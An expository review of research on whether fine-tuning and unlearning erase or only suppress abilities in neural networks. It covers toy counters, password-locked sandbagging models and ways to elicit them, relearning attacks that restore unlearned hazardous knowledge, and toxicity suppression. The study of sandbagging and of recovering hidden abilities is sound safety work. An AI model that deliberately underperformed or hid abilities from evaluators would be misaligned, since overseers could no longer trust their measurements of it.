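They began with pruning, which permanently sets chosen weights to zero. For each weight w, they computed the gradient of the loss on the old task, counting a's, and multiplied it by w. Setting w to zero lowers that loss by roughly this product, so they removed the weights with the largest products. In the grammar-trained model, they removed whole neurons, defined as rows of a weight matrix. In the weakly relevant case, after fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons out of several thousand restored the counting of a's but made the counting of b's worse. In the compiled network, removing a single weight could raise accuracy on a's by over 60%. The team also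 checked that the pruned network still gave a range of different answers, because a network that always gave the same common number would sometimes be right by chance.

This is where the word "wrapper" comes from. A few neurons turned the old result into the new one, and removing them brought the old result back. Suppression can also be less compact. Preference training against toxic text, for example, seems to work through small changes spread over many neurons.

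The next test used linear probes on the output of every block, at the position where the answer is due. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes recovered the number of a's about as well as in the base model. Their accuracy fell noticeably only when weak relevance was combined with the larger of the two learning rates compared.

A miniature jailbreak illustrates this. The team gave a model three tokens that all meant "count". In pre-training, two of them appeared only in requests to count a's. Fine-tuning used the third to teach the model to count b's. Afterwards, the model could not count a's when the request used the third token, but it counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b had been common enough in pre-training. Even when the model answered wrongly, probes found the number of a's in its middle layers.

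The compiled network's attention maps agree with the probes. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the network still attended to the a's. With perfectly correlated strings, it did so even at high learning rates, as expected if it counts a's and adds 1.

The fourth test, reverse fine-tuning, trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measures how quickly the skill returns. The control was a model trained from the start to count b's, which then had to learn to count a's. When the skill was strongly relevant, the old behaviour returned within about 100 to 1,000 steps, even where it had stopped completely. When the skill was weakly relevant, this took about 3,000 steps. The control took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and did so only with a larger learning rate.

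The team deliberately used a lower learning rate in the reverse stage than in the fine-tuning before it. The fine-tuned models still recovered, although the updates were too small to teach the control. This makes the comparison more convincing than the ratio of 3,000 to 4,500, which is modest by itself.

In a variant that more closely resembles safety training, the team trained the model to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's, so the originally correct answer became an error. Reverse fine-tuning undid this about as quickly as it undid ordinary fine-tuning, and probes could still recover the number of a's in most settings.

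### Deleted plot twists

Counting letters is very different from writing text, so Jain and colleagues repeated two of the tests on a 91-million-parameter model that writes short stories for children. It had been trained on TinyStories, a set of stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with labels such as "dialogue", "foreshadowing" or "twist", and had learned to write stories that match given labels. They then fine-tuned the model to try to remove its ability to write a twist.

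The team tried three versions. The plainest fine-tuned on stories without twists. Another did the same but also put the label "twist" on stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore the instruction. The last replaced the label "foreshadowing" with "twist". Afterwards the team trained every model on stories that all contained twists, together with a control model whose pre-training had included none. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was right 92% of the time on held-out stories, judged how many of the generated stories had a twist. These are the shares for the higher of the two fine-tuning learning rates:

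| Model | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories filtered out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtered, "twist" label on stories without one | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtered, "foreshadowing" relabelled "twist" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control, never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

At the other learning rate, the three fine-tuned models scored between 44% and 88% after 30 steps and between 81% and 94% after 3,000.

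Filtering alone hardly removed the behaviour, since 44% of the stories still had a twist before any retraining. The model that learned to ignore the label is a better test because it started at 12%, level with the control, though some of that 12% may be classifier error. After 30 steps it reached 56%, while the control reached 31%. All but one of the percentages in this experiment are rounded sixteenths, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The difference would then be nine stories against five, which could easily be chance. But all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 steps, which is less likely to be chance.

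The loss curves are stronger evidence because they do not depend on a small sample of generated stories. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Similarly, probes detected twists in the fine-tuned models' activations almost as well as in the base model's, though detection worsened somewhat more at the higher learning rate.

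### When the old computation did change

These results do not hold at every learning rate. The compiled counter is the clearest example, because its original mechanism is known exactly. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it at several learning rates on strings without the planted correlation.

At 10⁻³, the old attention pattern survived, but the network counted b's correctly in only 27% of strings. Because it had not learned the new task, the pattern's survival is weak evidence that circuits withstand fine-tuning. At 10⁻², the network counted b's with 98.8% accuracy and attended to both a's and b's. Fine-tuning had apparently added a second counter, and very gentle reverse fine-tuning restored the old behaviour. At 10⁻¹, the network counted b's with 100% accuracy, but the old attention pattern was distorted and reverse fine-tuning did not restore the counting of a's, which makes this the closest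 case to erasure in the study.

A second compiled program finds the fifth-largest letter in a string. Its first block sorts the letters and its third block reads off the fifth. Fine-tuning trained the network to find a letter of a different rank. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the sorting stayed intact, the reading step changed, and accuracy was 91.1%. This is a very clean example of rewiring, in which an old component feeds a changed one. At 10⁻³ and 10⁻², the sorting broke down and accuracy was only 28.5% and 52.6%. Jain and colleagues attribute poor performance on the new task to this damage. Yet the sorting also broke down at 10⁻¹, and the network still reached 99.3% on strings like those it had trained on. It must have used another method, which was right only 34.5% of the time on strings with the planted correlation.

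The grammar-trained models follow the same pattern less sharply. Where b had been rare in pre-training, pruning could recover the old skill after fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶ whatever the share of correlated strings in the fine-tuning data. At 10⁻⁵ it worked only if some of the strings were correlated, and at 10⁻⁴ only if all of them were. Reverse fine-tuning still revived the skill after training at 10⁻⁴. Some of these models therefore fit neither "wrapped" nor "erased", because they had no small set of neurons whose removal would restore the skill, but they kept something that made relearning quick.

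The effect of the learning rate fits the two timescales that Luo and colleagues found in their grammar experiments. If the same law holds for these runs, which all lasted 10,000 steps, raising the rate tenfold moves a run ten times further towards losing the behaviour and a hundred times further towards losing what supports it. Anyone claiming that fine-tuning leaves capabilities intact should therefore report the learning rate and the number of steps.

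The effect of the correlation is a bigger problem for the wrapper account. When every fine-tuning string has one more b than a, the network needs the number of a's to get the right answer. Any update that damaged the old counter would raise the loss, so its survival is unsurprising. In these cases the old circuit still runs and drives the output, with 1 added at the end, so fine-tuning has not disabled it. A model that has learned to refuse requests for malware may have no such use for its knowledge of malware. The twist experiment and the variant with deliberately wrong answers are better evidence about that situation, because their new tasks did not depend on the old result.

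*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, suggests, based on this study and the work of Prakash and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, that current fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow edits. That is a fair summary for low learning rates and short runs, but the compiled counter trained at a learning rate of 10⁻¹ shows that gradient descent is not inherently limited to shallow edits.

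### What a probe can prove

The network may not use the number of a's, even though a linear probe can read it. The random-label comparison, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 as "control tasks", guards only against probes that learn the task by themselves. Belinkov's 2022 review of probing classifiers discusses their shortcomings at length, and Jain and colleagues cite it as one reason for combining several methods.

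This worry is serious for counting tasks. Suppose a network learned to count only b's, using an attention head that averages over the last 40 letters. If each letter contributes its own direction to the average, the result contains the share of a's as well as the share of b's, and a linear probe can read off either. The probe's success would then suggest that the network can count a's, even though it never needed to. A random-label control would not catch this, because the probe is not memorising anything. A network that never learned to count a's would be a better control. The twist experiment includes a control of this kind, which makes its probe results easier to trust.

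But those probes have a different weakness, which is that they measure whether the model recognises a twist, while fine-tuning was supposed to remove its ability to write one. They take the average activation over the last ten tokens of a finished story and classify whether the story contained a twist. The two abilities are related, since a model can hardly predict stories with twists well if it cannot recognise them, but a model might lose the ability to write twists and still recognise them.

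A broader problem is that this definition of capability makes survival the expected finding. A readout at any layer counts, so the criterion is easy to meet, especially in the early layers, where the activations are still close to the input. Taken literally, with a readout over all positions, even an untrained network would meet the definition for counting a's, because the readout could give each "a" the value 1 and every other letter 0, and add them up. Jain and colleagues avoid this by probing only at the answer position. Still, under such a definition fine-tuning deletes a capability only if it destroys information, and training puts little pressure on a network to discard information that does not interfere with its performance.

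Where pruning works, it largely answers these objections. After the 5 to 15 neurons are removed, the network's own output layer produces the number of a's, so no outside classifier is needed. The test scores outputs, so it doesn't depend on how one defines a capability. Pruning also adds no new weights, so whatever counts the a's afterwards must have been in the remaining ones. However, the search for neurons to remove used the old task's correct answers, so it could in principle have assembled a rough counter from parts that served other purposes. This seems unlikely with so few neurons removed, and running the same search on a network that had never counted a's would test it.

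The larger reservation is that pruning worked best where relevance was weak, the learning rate was low and the correlation was strong, which are the cases where the network still needed its old counter. In other cases, the claim that the old skill survived relies on probes and reverse fine-tuning. Reverse fine-tuning also scores outputs, but it shares the weakness of all relearning tests, which is that retraining gives the network new information about the task.

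### Later experiments with artificial data

Zheng and colleagues found a way to reduce that last problem. They trained a language model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see whether the old facts survived, they retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and even a model taken from the end of training on the new people recovered to 96%.

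With counting, every retraining example carries information about the same rule, so a quick recovery may be partly new learning. New learning cannot explain the recovery of arbitrary facts, because retraining on one invented person's birthday cannot teach a model another's. For factual recall, the claim that fine-tuning hides more than it deletes therefore has better support here than in the original study. Zheng and colleagues also found that the lowest layers played a large part in the damage. When they froze those layers, accuracy on the old task after sequential training was 44% instead of 11%.

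The simplified memory model of Palit and colleagues makes it possible to derive on paper the shared shift that hides old facts. It stores facts as pairs of a key (the subject) and a value (the answer). The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction belonging to that fact alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A first weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. A normalisation step rescales that state to a fixed length, and a second matrix reads out the answer.

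Now train only on new facts b. If δ_b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of b, a small training step moves the hidden state of an *old* fact a in proportion to

−(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α · δ̄

where n is the number of new facts and δ̄ the average of their gradients. The approximation holds because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the overlap between two keys is close to α. The right-hand side does not depend on a, so every old state moves by the same vector.

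The later reversal of the shift depends on the normalisation step. As the shift grows, normalisation shrinks the part of each state specific to a single fact, which starts to hurt performance on the new facts once the network has learned them. Versions of the network without normalisation never recovered the old facts.

The same derivation also limits the claim that fine-tuning only hides what was already there. The terms that the approximation leaves out are small, but they differ from fact to fact and add up. They push each old state towards the answers of whichever new facts have similar keys, and no later step reverses this. The hiding and this shift happen at the same time, and a test early in training will mostly detect the hiding.

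Palit and colleagues then tried an edit similar to the pruning test on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning the model on new facts, they took the change in each weight matrix and removed its largest component (the rank-one matrix that accounts for most of the change). This restored most of the old facts that had disappeared. As a control, they removed a random component of the same size, which had no effect. When the new facts concerned real products, where the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, the old facts never came back during training, but the edit still recovered most of them.

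Theory also provides a possible counterexample, though for a very simplified model. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the optimal weights before and after fine-tuning for transformers with linear attention, which leave out the softmax. Fine-tuning all parameters to do a task without examples in the prompt can damage the model's ability to learn from such examples. Training only the value matrix, which determines what a head copies but not where it attends, improves performance on the task and preserves that ability. The result concerns accuracy and does not show whether the mechanism survives.

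How the base model was pretrained may also matter. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of five tokens. Each prompt contained four strings, either all followed by their first token or all followed by their last, and the model had to infer the rule and apply it to a fifth string. Some networks saw both rules equally often from the start. Others began with 90% of examples from one rule and moved gradually to an even mix. All 100 networks with the uneven start learned both rules, compared with 22 of the 100 that started with an even mix.

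The two groups of networks had different circuits. In those trained on the even mix, both rules relied on the second layer's attention block, and replacing that block's output with its average cut accuracy to 51.9% on one rule and 42.9% on the other. In those first trained mostly on copying the last token, the same ablation cut accuracy on copying the first token to 2% but left accuracy on copying the last at 99%, because copying the last token relied mainly on the MLP.

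Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to output a refusal token for one rule and keep answering for the other. Networks with a shared pathway also refused on the rule they were supposed to keep answering, mostly early in fine-tuning. This happened much less in networks with separate pathways. Activation patching showed that this was because refusals were triggered by the components that had carried the task before fine-tuning, not by a separate change at the output.

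Here fine-tuning rewired the existing path so that it led to a refusal, and where two tasks shared the path, it was hard to block one without the other. This does not fit the view that training can suppress any capability by adding a wrapper. The patching experiment measured refusals, so it does not show whether the network still computed the token it no longer gave.

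## Hidden and unlearned abilities in language models

Jain and colleagues wrote a known circuit into the weights of their letter counter, but nobody can do this with a large language model. Researchers can instead train a large model to hide an ability they have already measured, or to lose a chosen set of facts, and then see which tests detect what remains.

### Locking an ability behind a password

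A password-locked model shows an ability only when a particular phrase is in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained the password and a weak model when it did not. For programming, the strong model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on solutions by GPT-4, and the weak one was Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned another copy of the DeepSeek model on solutions from both, putting the password before and after the problem when the solution came from the strong model.

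The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most problems without it had another sentence in its place, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that only the right phrase would unlock the ability. The trained model resembles network C, the toy letter counter that worked only when a string contained "#". Without the password, the model programs about as badly as Pythia-1B, but its performance with the password shows that its weights contain the ability to program much better.

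Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models on mathematics, on explaining bugs in code and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They then tried to recover each ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Using 512 answers worked little better than using 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole solution.

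Fine-tuning on examples from one subject also unlocked other subjects, even when each subject had its own password. This suggests that fine-tuning disabled a locking mechanism shared across subjects, although the models with several passwords were less well locked to begin with. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password. An evaluator who has only mediocre examples could therefore badly underestimate a model's abilities.

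Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers also worked if the locked model already gave some correct answers. It generally failed on models that produced random tokens without the password, because they gave almost no correct answers to reward. Li and Liu's idea of accessible support predicts this failure, even though the ability was in the weights.

These locks came from fine-tuning, which may be easy to undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some had the lock from the start of training, and others got it only after learning the task. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still a small amount.

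In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock by applying circuit-breaking, a training method that pushes a model's activations on chosen inputs away from their old values while keeping its activations on other inputs unchanged. They then compared several ways of recovering the hidden ability. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), steering failed, while prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

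### Setting one coordinate

Le and colleagues thought that steering had failed because it added a fixed vector, whose effect depends on where the activations were before. Reference-grafting instead sets the activations to a chosen position along one direction.

The method starts by running about 40 questions with and without the password and recording the residual stream at the last token. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. The average position of the with-password activations along v is t*. In a run without the password, the method then replaces each activation vector h with

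h − (h · v) v + t* v

This replaces the component of h along v with t*. A search selects at most five layers for the edit, choosing those that bring the model's answer probabilities closest to the ones it gives with the password. The search does not use the correct answers.

The team tried this on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using grade-school science questions. For five of these models, the table shows the percentage of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy that each method closed on held-out questions. Values above 100 mean accuracy ended slightly higher than with the password.

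| Locked model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Coordinate set to zero | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, grafting closed 94% to 101% of the gap, while the same edit along a random direction closed at most 1%.

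Setting the coordinate to zero is a standard way to ablate a direction, but it often fails here, and Le and colleagues can explain why. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state is at −28 along v and the unlocked state is at +68. When they moved the coordinate from one to the other in small steps, accuracy stayed at the locked level, rose steeply about 61% of the way along (at about +31), and then levelled off. Zero is only 29% of the way along, so ablation leaves accuracy at the locked level. A steering vector slightly too short to reach the rise would also appear to do nothing.

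The same procedure gave less consistent results in other tests. On the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it closed 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. For code, it closed 92% or more in three models specialised in programming but 39% in a general one, which also became less fluent. A direction found with school science questions recovered hidden answers about hazardous biology, so the lock seems to depend little on the subject. How the model came to underperform matters a great deal, since a direction taken from a model that had only been told to answer wrongly did not help one that had learned to do so through fine-tuning.

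Grafting failed on a circuit-broken version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it widened the gap by 11%, and fine-tuning also recovered little. But the model still answered well with the password, and removing the circuit-breaking weights turned it back into an ordinary locked model. In the terms used here, the ability was suppressed, but a tester without the password would have seen both methods fail and might well have called it erased.

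Scoring only the answer letter can overstate how much of an ability has been recovered. When Le and colleagues scored the circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues this way, grafting seemed to close 89% of its gap. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% counting only coherent answers.

Grafting needs examples of the model performing well, and here those came from using the password. A version that worked without the password closed only about 28% of the gap on hazardous knowledge. This limitation is serious for auditing an unfamiliar model but matters much less for studying how a known lock works.

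### Removing attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose relations to one another change when a model sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test. They gave four models the same 400 questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and the other for wrong ones. For every pair of heads, they measured how closely the two outputs varied together across questions, and treated the strongest 25% of pairs as links in a network.

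They then divided the heads into communities, which are groups of heads with many links to one another under the honest prompt. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their communities in all four models and with all four methods of finding the communities. In all sixteen comparisons, rewording the honest prompt changed the number of links less than sandbagging did.

The intervention zeroes the output of the heads that lost the most links, at the last token of the prompt. In one experiment, this raised the sandbagging accuracy of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on MMLU from about 24% to 53%, while removing the same number of random heads resulted in 22%. In the main experiments, accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points. The gain depends on the setup. When Niyigaba and colleagues also supplied the opening phrase of the model's answer (a prefill),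 the Mistral model reached only 37%.

Instructing a model to answer wrongly does not change its weights, so those results are weak evidence about fine-tuning. The password-locked models of Hofstätter and colleagues are more relevant. For these models, Niyigaba and colleagues chose heads without using the password, and used the model's behaviour with a prefill as a proxy for honest behaviour. They also tried a trained version of the intervention, which starts with the chosen heads' output at zero and learns a small replacement for it from correct answers. The table shows each method's accuracy.

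| Method | Locked Mistral, base | Locked Mistral, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| Prefill and head removal | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Five examples and head removal | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Noise added to all weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Trained replacement for chosen heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |

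The trained replacement clearly outperformed fine-tuning and noise injection. But a prefill did about as well without any training, and removing heads raised the prompting methods' scores by at most 1.4 points. So the network analysis did very little to help recover the ability in these two models.

The low scores for fine-tuning also seem to contradict Le and colleagues, who found that it closed 90% or more of the gap. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used four correct answers in their main comparisons of training methods, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. But the amount of data does not explain everything, because the same full fine-tuning reached 58% on the circuit-broken version of the base model, which was supposed to be harder to unlock.

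### Did the intervention supply the ability?

In all these experiments, a model gives better answers after someone changes it or its prompt, but the change itself may have supplied the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary, which would let a model translate words it had never learned. Fine-tuning and patching can also supply an ability.

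One reply is that the interventions contain too little information to supply the abilities themselves. Reference-grafting makes the same edit for every question, so it cannot contain the answers to 100 questions that were not used to fit it. Setting heads to zero also adds no information specific to a question. One worked programming problem is unlikely to teach a model to solve a large variety of others. If the knowledge had not already been in the weights, a fixed edit should have left accuracy on four-option questions at around 25%.

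The locked accuracies support the same conclusion. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy was 98 percentage points, so the locked model was right at most 2% of the time, far less often than blind guessing would be. A model can hardly avoid the right answer so consistently unless something inside it tracks which answer is right.

This reasoning is weaker for methods that involve training. When Niyigaba and colleagues put their trained replacement into random heads of the prompted Mistral model, accuracy on MMLU still rose from about 24% to 55%, compared with 71% for the chosen heads. Much of the gain evidently came from training on a few correct answers, regardless of which heads were used. This training probably taught the model to answer honestly, since a few answers contain almost none of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

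As with relearning tests, the most direct control is to apply the same procedure to a model that never had the ability. None of the three studies did this with a matched model. Greenblatt and colleagues came closest. They fine-tuned their weak model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one on a tenth of the problems, and it remained weak. But Pythia-1B is much smaller than the locked model and had different pre-training, so it may have learned less from each example. Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers. This raised accuracy slightly on two of four tasks, far less than good answers did, so the content of the examples mattered.

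Le and colleagues used a random direction, random noise and the unlocked model as controls. Niyigaba and colleagues used random heads, including sets matched by layer and by the size of their output. These controls show that the choice of direction or heads matters, but a direction that supplied a missing ability, rather than revealing a hidden one, could give the same results.

A better control for grafting seems feasible. Researchers could take a model whose pre-training data left out one subject, lock it on the other subjects, and then graft. Accuracy should return on the subjects the model had learned and stay at chance on the missing one.

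### When patching misleads

Even if the ability was in the model, patching can misrepresent how the model normally uses it, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose, for example, that a layer holds two numbers, (a, b). The first is +1 when the password is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read only b, which is 0 on every normal input. Neither number carries information about the password to the output, and patching either one alone doesn't change the output.

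Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The state without the password is (−1, 0), at −1/√2 along v. The state with the password is (1, 0), at +1/√2. Moving the first state to the second position adds √2 · v, which is (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now b is 1, and the output changes. A researcher might conclude that v carries the password signal, but the patch has activated a path that the model never otherwise uses. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real language models.

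In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include even explanations that researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They also attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic above holds regardless of how illusions are defined or how often they occur, so researchers need more evidence than a successful patch along one direction to establish the model's normal mechanism.

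The warning applies to reference-grafting, which Le and colleagues describe as equivalent to patching along one dimension with an average as the source. They choose v as the difference between two averages, which gives some protection. In the example, that difference points only along a, and patching along it does nothing. Misleading directions are more likely when a search picks v for its effect on the output. But they pick their layers for their effect on the output, and they write a value measured at the last token into every position, which could push the model into unusual states.

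If grafting worked through an unusual path, Le and colleagues would be wrong about where the lock is and how it works, but their conclusion that the model can answer the questions would still hold, because the patch does not contain the answers.

### Unlearned facts that come back

An unlearned model has no password that could unlock the knowledge and prove that any of it survives. One common unlearning method, gradient difference, trains the model to do worse on unwanted text and better on other text. Another, RMU, disturbs the activations in some layers when the model reads unwanted text. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and a third method, LLMU, in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*. Rephrasing the questions or adding five examples to the prompt could raise accuracy on the supposedly lost material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data, which could not have taught the missing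 facts, restored almost all of the original performance.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Take a question whose answer cannot be guessed, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the resulting weights would not have been predictably different had the other answer been true. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process, the condition is

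I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they devised a test. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and measured its accuracy on the rest. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, retraining cannot teach the model the facts it is tested on if the facts are independent. Each test set had 157 questions, and most experiments used Llama 3 8B.

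For facts from pre-training, such as the years of historical events, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on unrelated questions to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the facts it was meant to remove.

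RMU also shows that probes can miss surviving knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, although jailbreak prompts can still extract the information. This is probably because RMU disrupts the activations that probes read but leaves the facts in the weights.

The study includes a control that the password experiments lacked. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, which no model could have seen in pre-training. They took a model that had never learned any of them, retrained it on four-fifths of the list, and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so retraining on some of the birth years taught it little or nothing about the others. They could not run this control for the historical facts because Llama had already learned them, so the conclusion there depends on the facts being independent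 of one another.

### What erasure might look like

The invented birthdays also came closest to being erased in that study. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on them and then applied each unlearning method. After RMU, retraining brought most of the birthdays back. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, accuracy recovered to less than 35% of the original model's level. This means it was also below 35% in absolute terms, close to the accuracy of the model that never learned the birthdays.

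A second experiment makes it less likely that the test simply missed hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger trained a model on birthdays with the upper half of its layers frozen, so the knowledge had to go into the lower half. They then applied gradient difference to the upper half alone, leaving the lower half unchanged. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. Retraining can therefore recover birthdays that gradient difference has hidden, yet it recovered few when gradient difference could change every layer. The two experiments differed in other ways, and a different attack might still recover more.

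Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easy to remove because the model had learned them through fine-tuning, and they cite Jain and colleagues as evidence that such changes tend to be shallow. If so, fine-tuning can erase what recent fine-tuning added while leaving most knowledge from pre-training in place. Tests that teach a model new facts and then remove them would make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

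*Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong et al., 2024) looked for surviving knowledge in the weights and identified MLP value vectors that promote words related to a single concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly prevented the model from using them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge more effectively and made the models harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts. This finding is more specific than a relearning curve because it identifies weights that store the knowledge and survive the unlearning training.

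The clearest comparison is with models that never saw the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions about such biology but kept their other abilities.

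The filtered models also substantially resisted attacks that fine-tuned them on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training could withstand. Earlier methods usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' resistance is expected if the knowledge is missing, but slow relearning alone would not prove that it is, as *DETER* showed.

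Although the filtered models lacked the dangerous information, they could still read, reason about and use it when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit-breaking helped block this, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with information supplied in the prompt.

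## How training suppresses toxic and unsafe output

Developers train models to stop writing certain things, such as insults or answers to dangerous requests, more often than they use unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge. For toxic text, researchers have studied how this training affects individual neurons. An early study of GPT-2 medium concluded that the network learns to avoid activating a small number of neurons that promote toxic text. Later work on four models found that avoiding these neurons explains only a small part of the training's effect.

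### From a toxicity probe to toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues started with the toxicity probe they had trained on GPT-2 medium, a vector w of 1,024 numbers. Each MLP neuron's value vector also has 1,024 numbers, so they could compare it directly with w. They ranked the model's 98,304 value vectors by cosine similarity with w (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, −1 for opposite vectors) and kept the top 128.

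A value vector that points the same way as the probe does not necessarily make the model write toxic words. To check, Lee and colleagues worked out which tokens each vector promotes. Let e_t be the embedding of token t, the vector that the model uses to represent it. If no later layer intervenes, a neuron with activation m and value vector v multiplies the probability of token t, before rescaling, by

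exp( m · (e_t · v) )

The tokens with the largest e_t · v therefore gain most. For one neuron in layer 19, these are mostly swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". For a neuron in layer 12, they include "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". On 295 prompts that led GPT-2 to output a particular swear word, the layers that raised the word's probability most were all MLP layers, which supports the focus on MLPs.

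The vectors also affect what the model writes. When Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the layer-19 neuron's value vector from the last layer, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the score further.

### A shift away from the toxic neurons

For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the clean ones, and the toxic ones came from a technique that pushes its activations towards text that the same probe labels toxic. This makes the case a little artificial, because training penalised text built to lie along the probe's direction. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and toxicity fell to 0.208.

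Training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version, so the toxic value vectors still promote much the same words. But the network can still compute something different, and plainly does, since a similarity of 0.99 allows a perpendicular change of about 14% of a vector's length.

On the toxic prompts, however, these neurons fired less than before. Their keys k were nearly unchanged, so the residual stream x that the keys are matched against must have changed. Lee and colleagues measured the difference just before an MLP,

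δ = x_DPO − x_base

and found that at layer 19 it pointed in a similar direction from prompt to prompt, away from the region where the toxic neuron fires. If k · x was 2 before training and k · δ is −1.5, the neuron now receives 0.5 and contributes much less.

The shift came largely from value vectors in earlier MLPs, even though most of those vectors had moved in the direction opposite to δ. This happened because GELU, the nonlinear function that GPT-2 uses, gives a small negative number for most neurons that are not firing, and a negative activation reverses the direction of a value vector's contribution. If such a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training moves its value vector by −0.001 along δ, its contribution along δ changes by −0.1 × −0.001 = +0.0001. Across 10,000 such neurons, these changes add up to a shift of 1.

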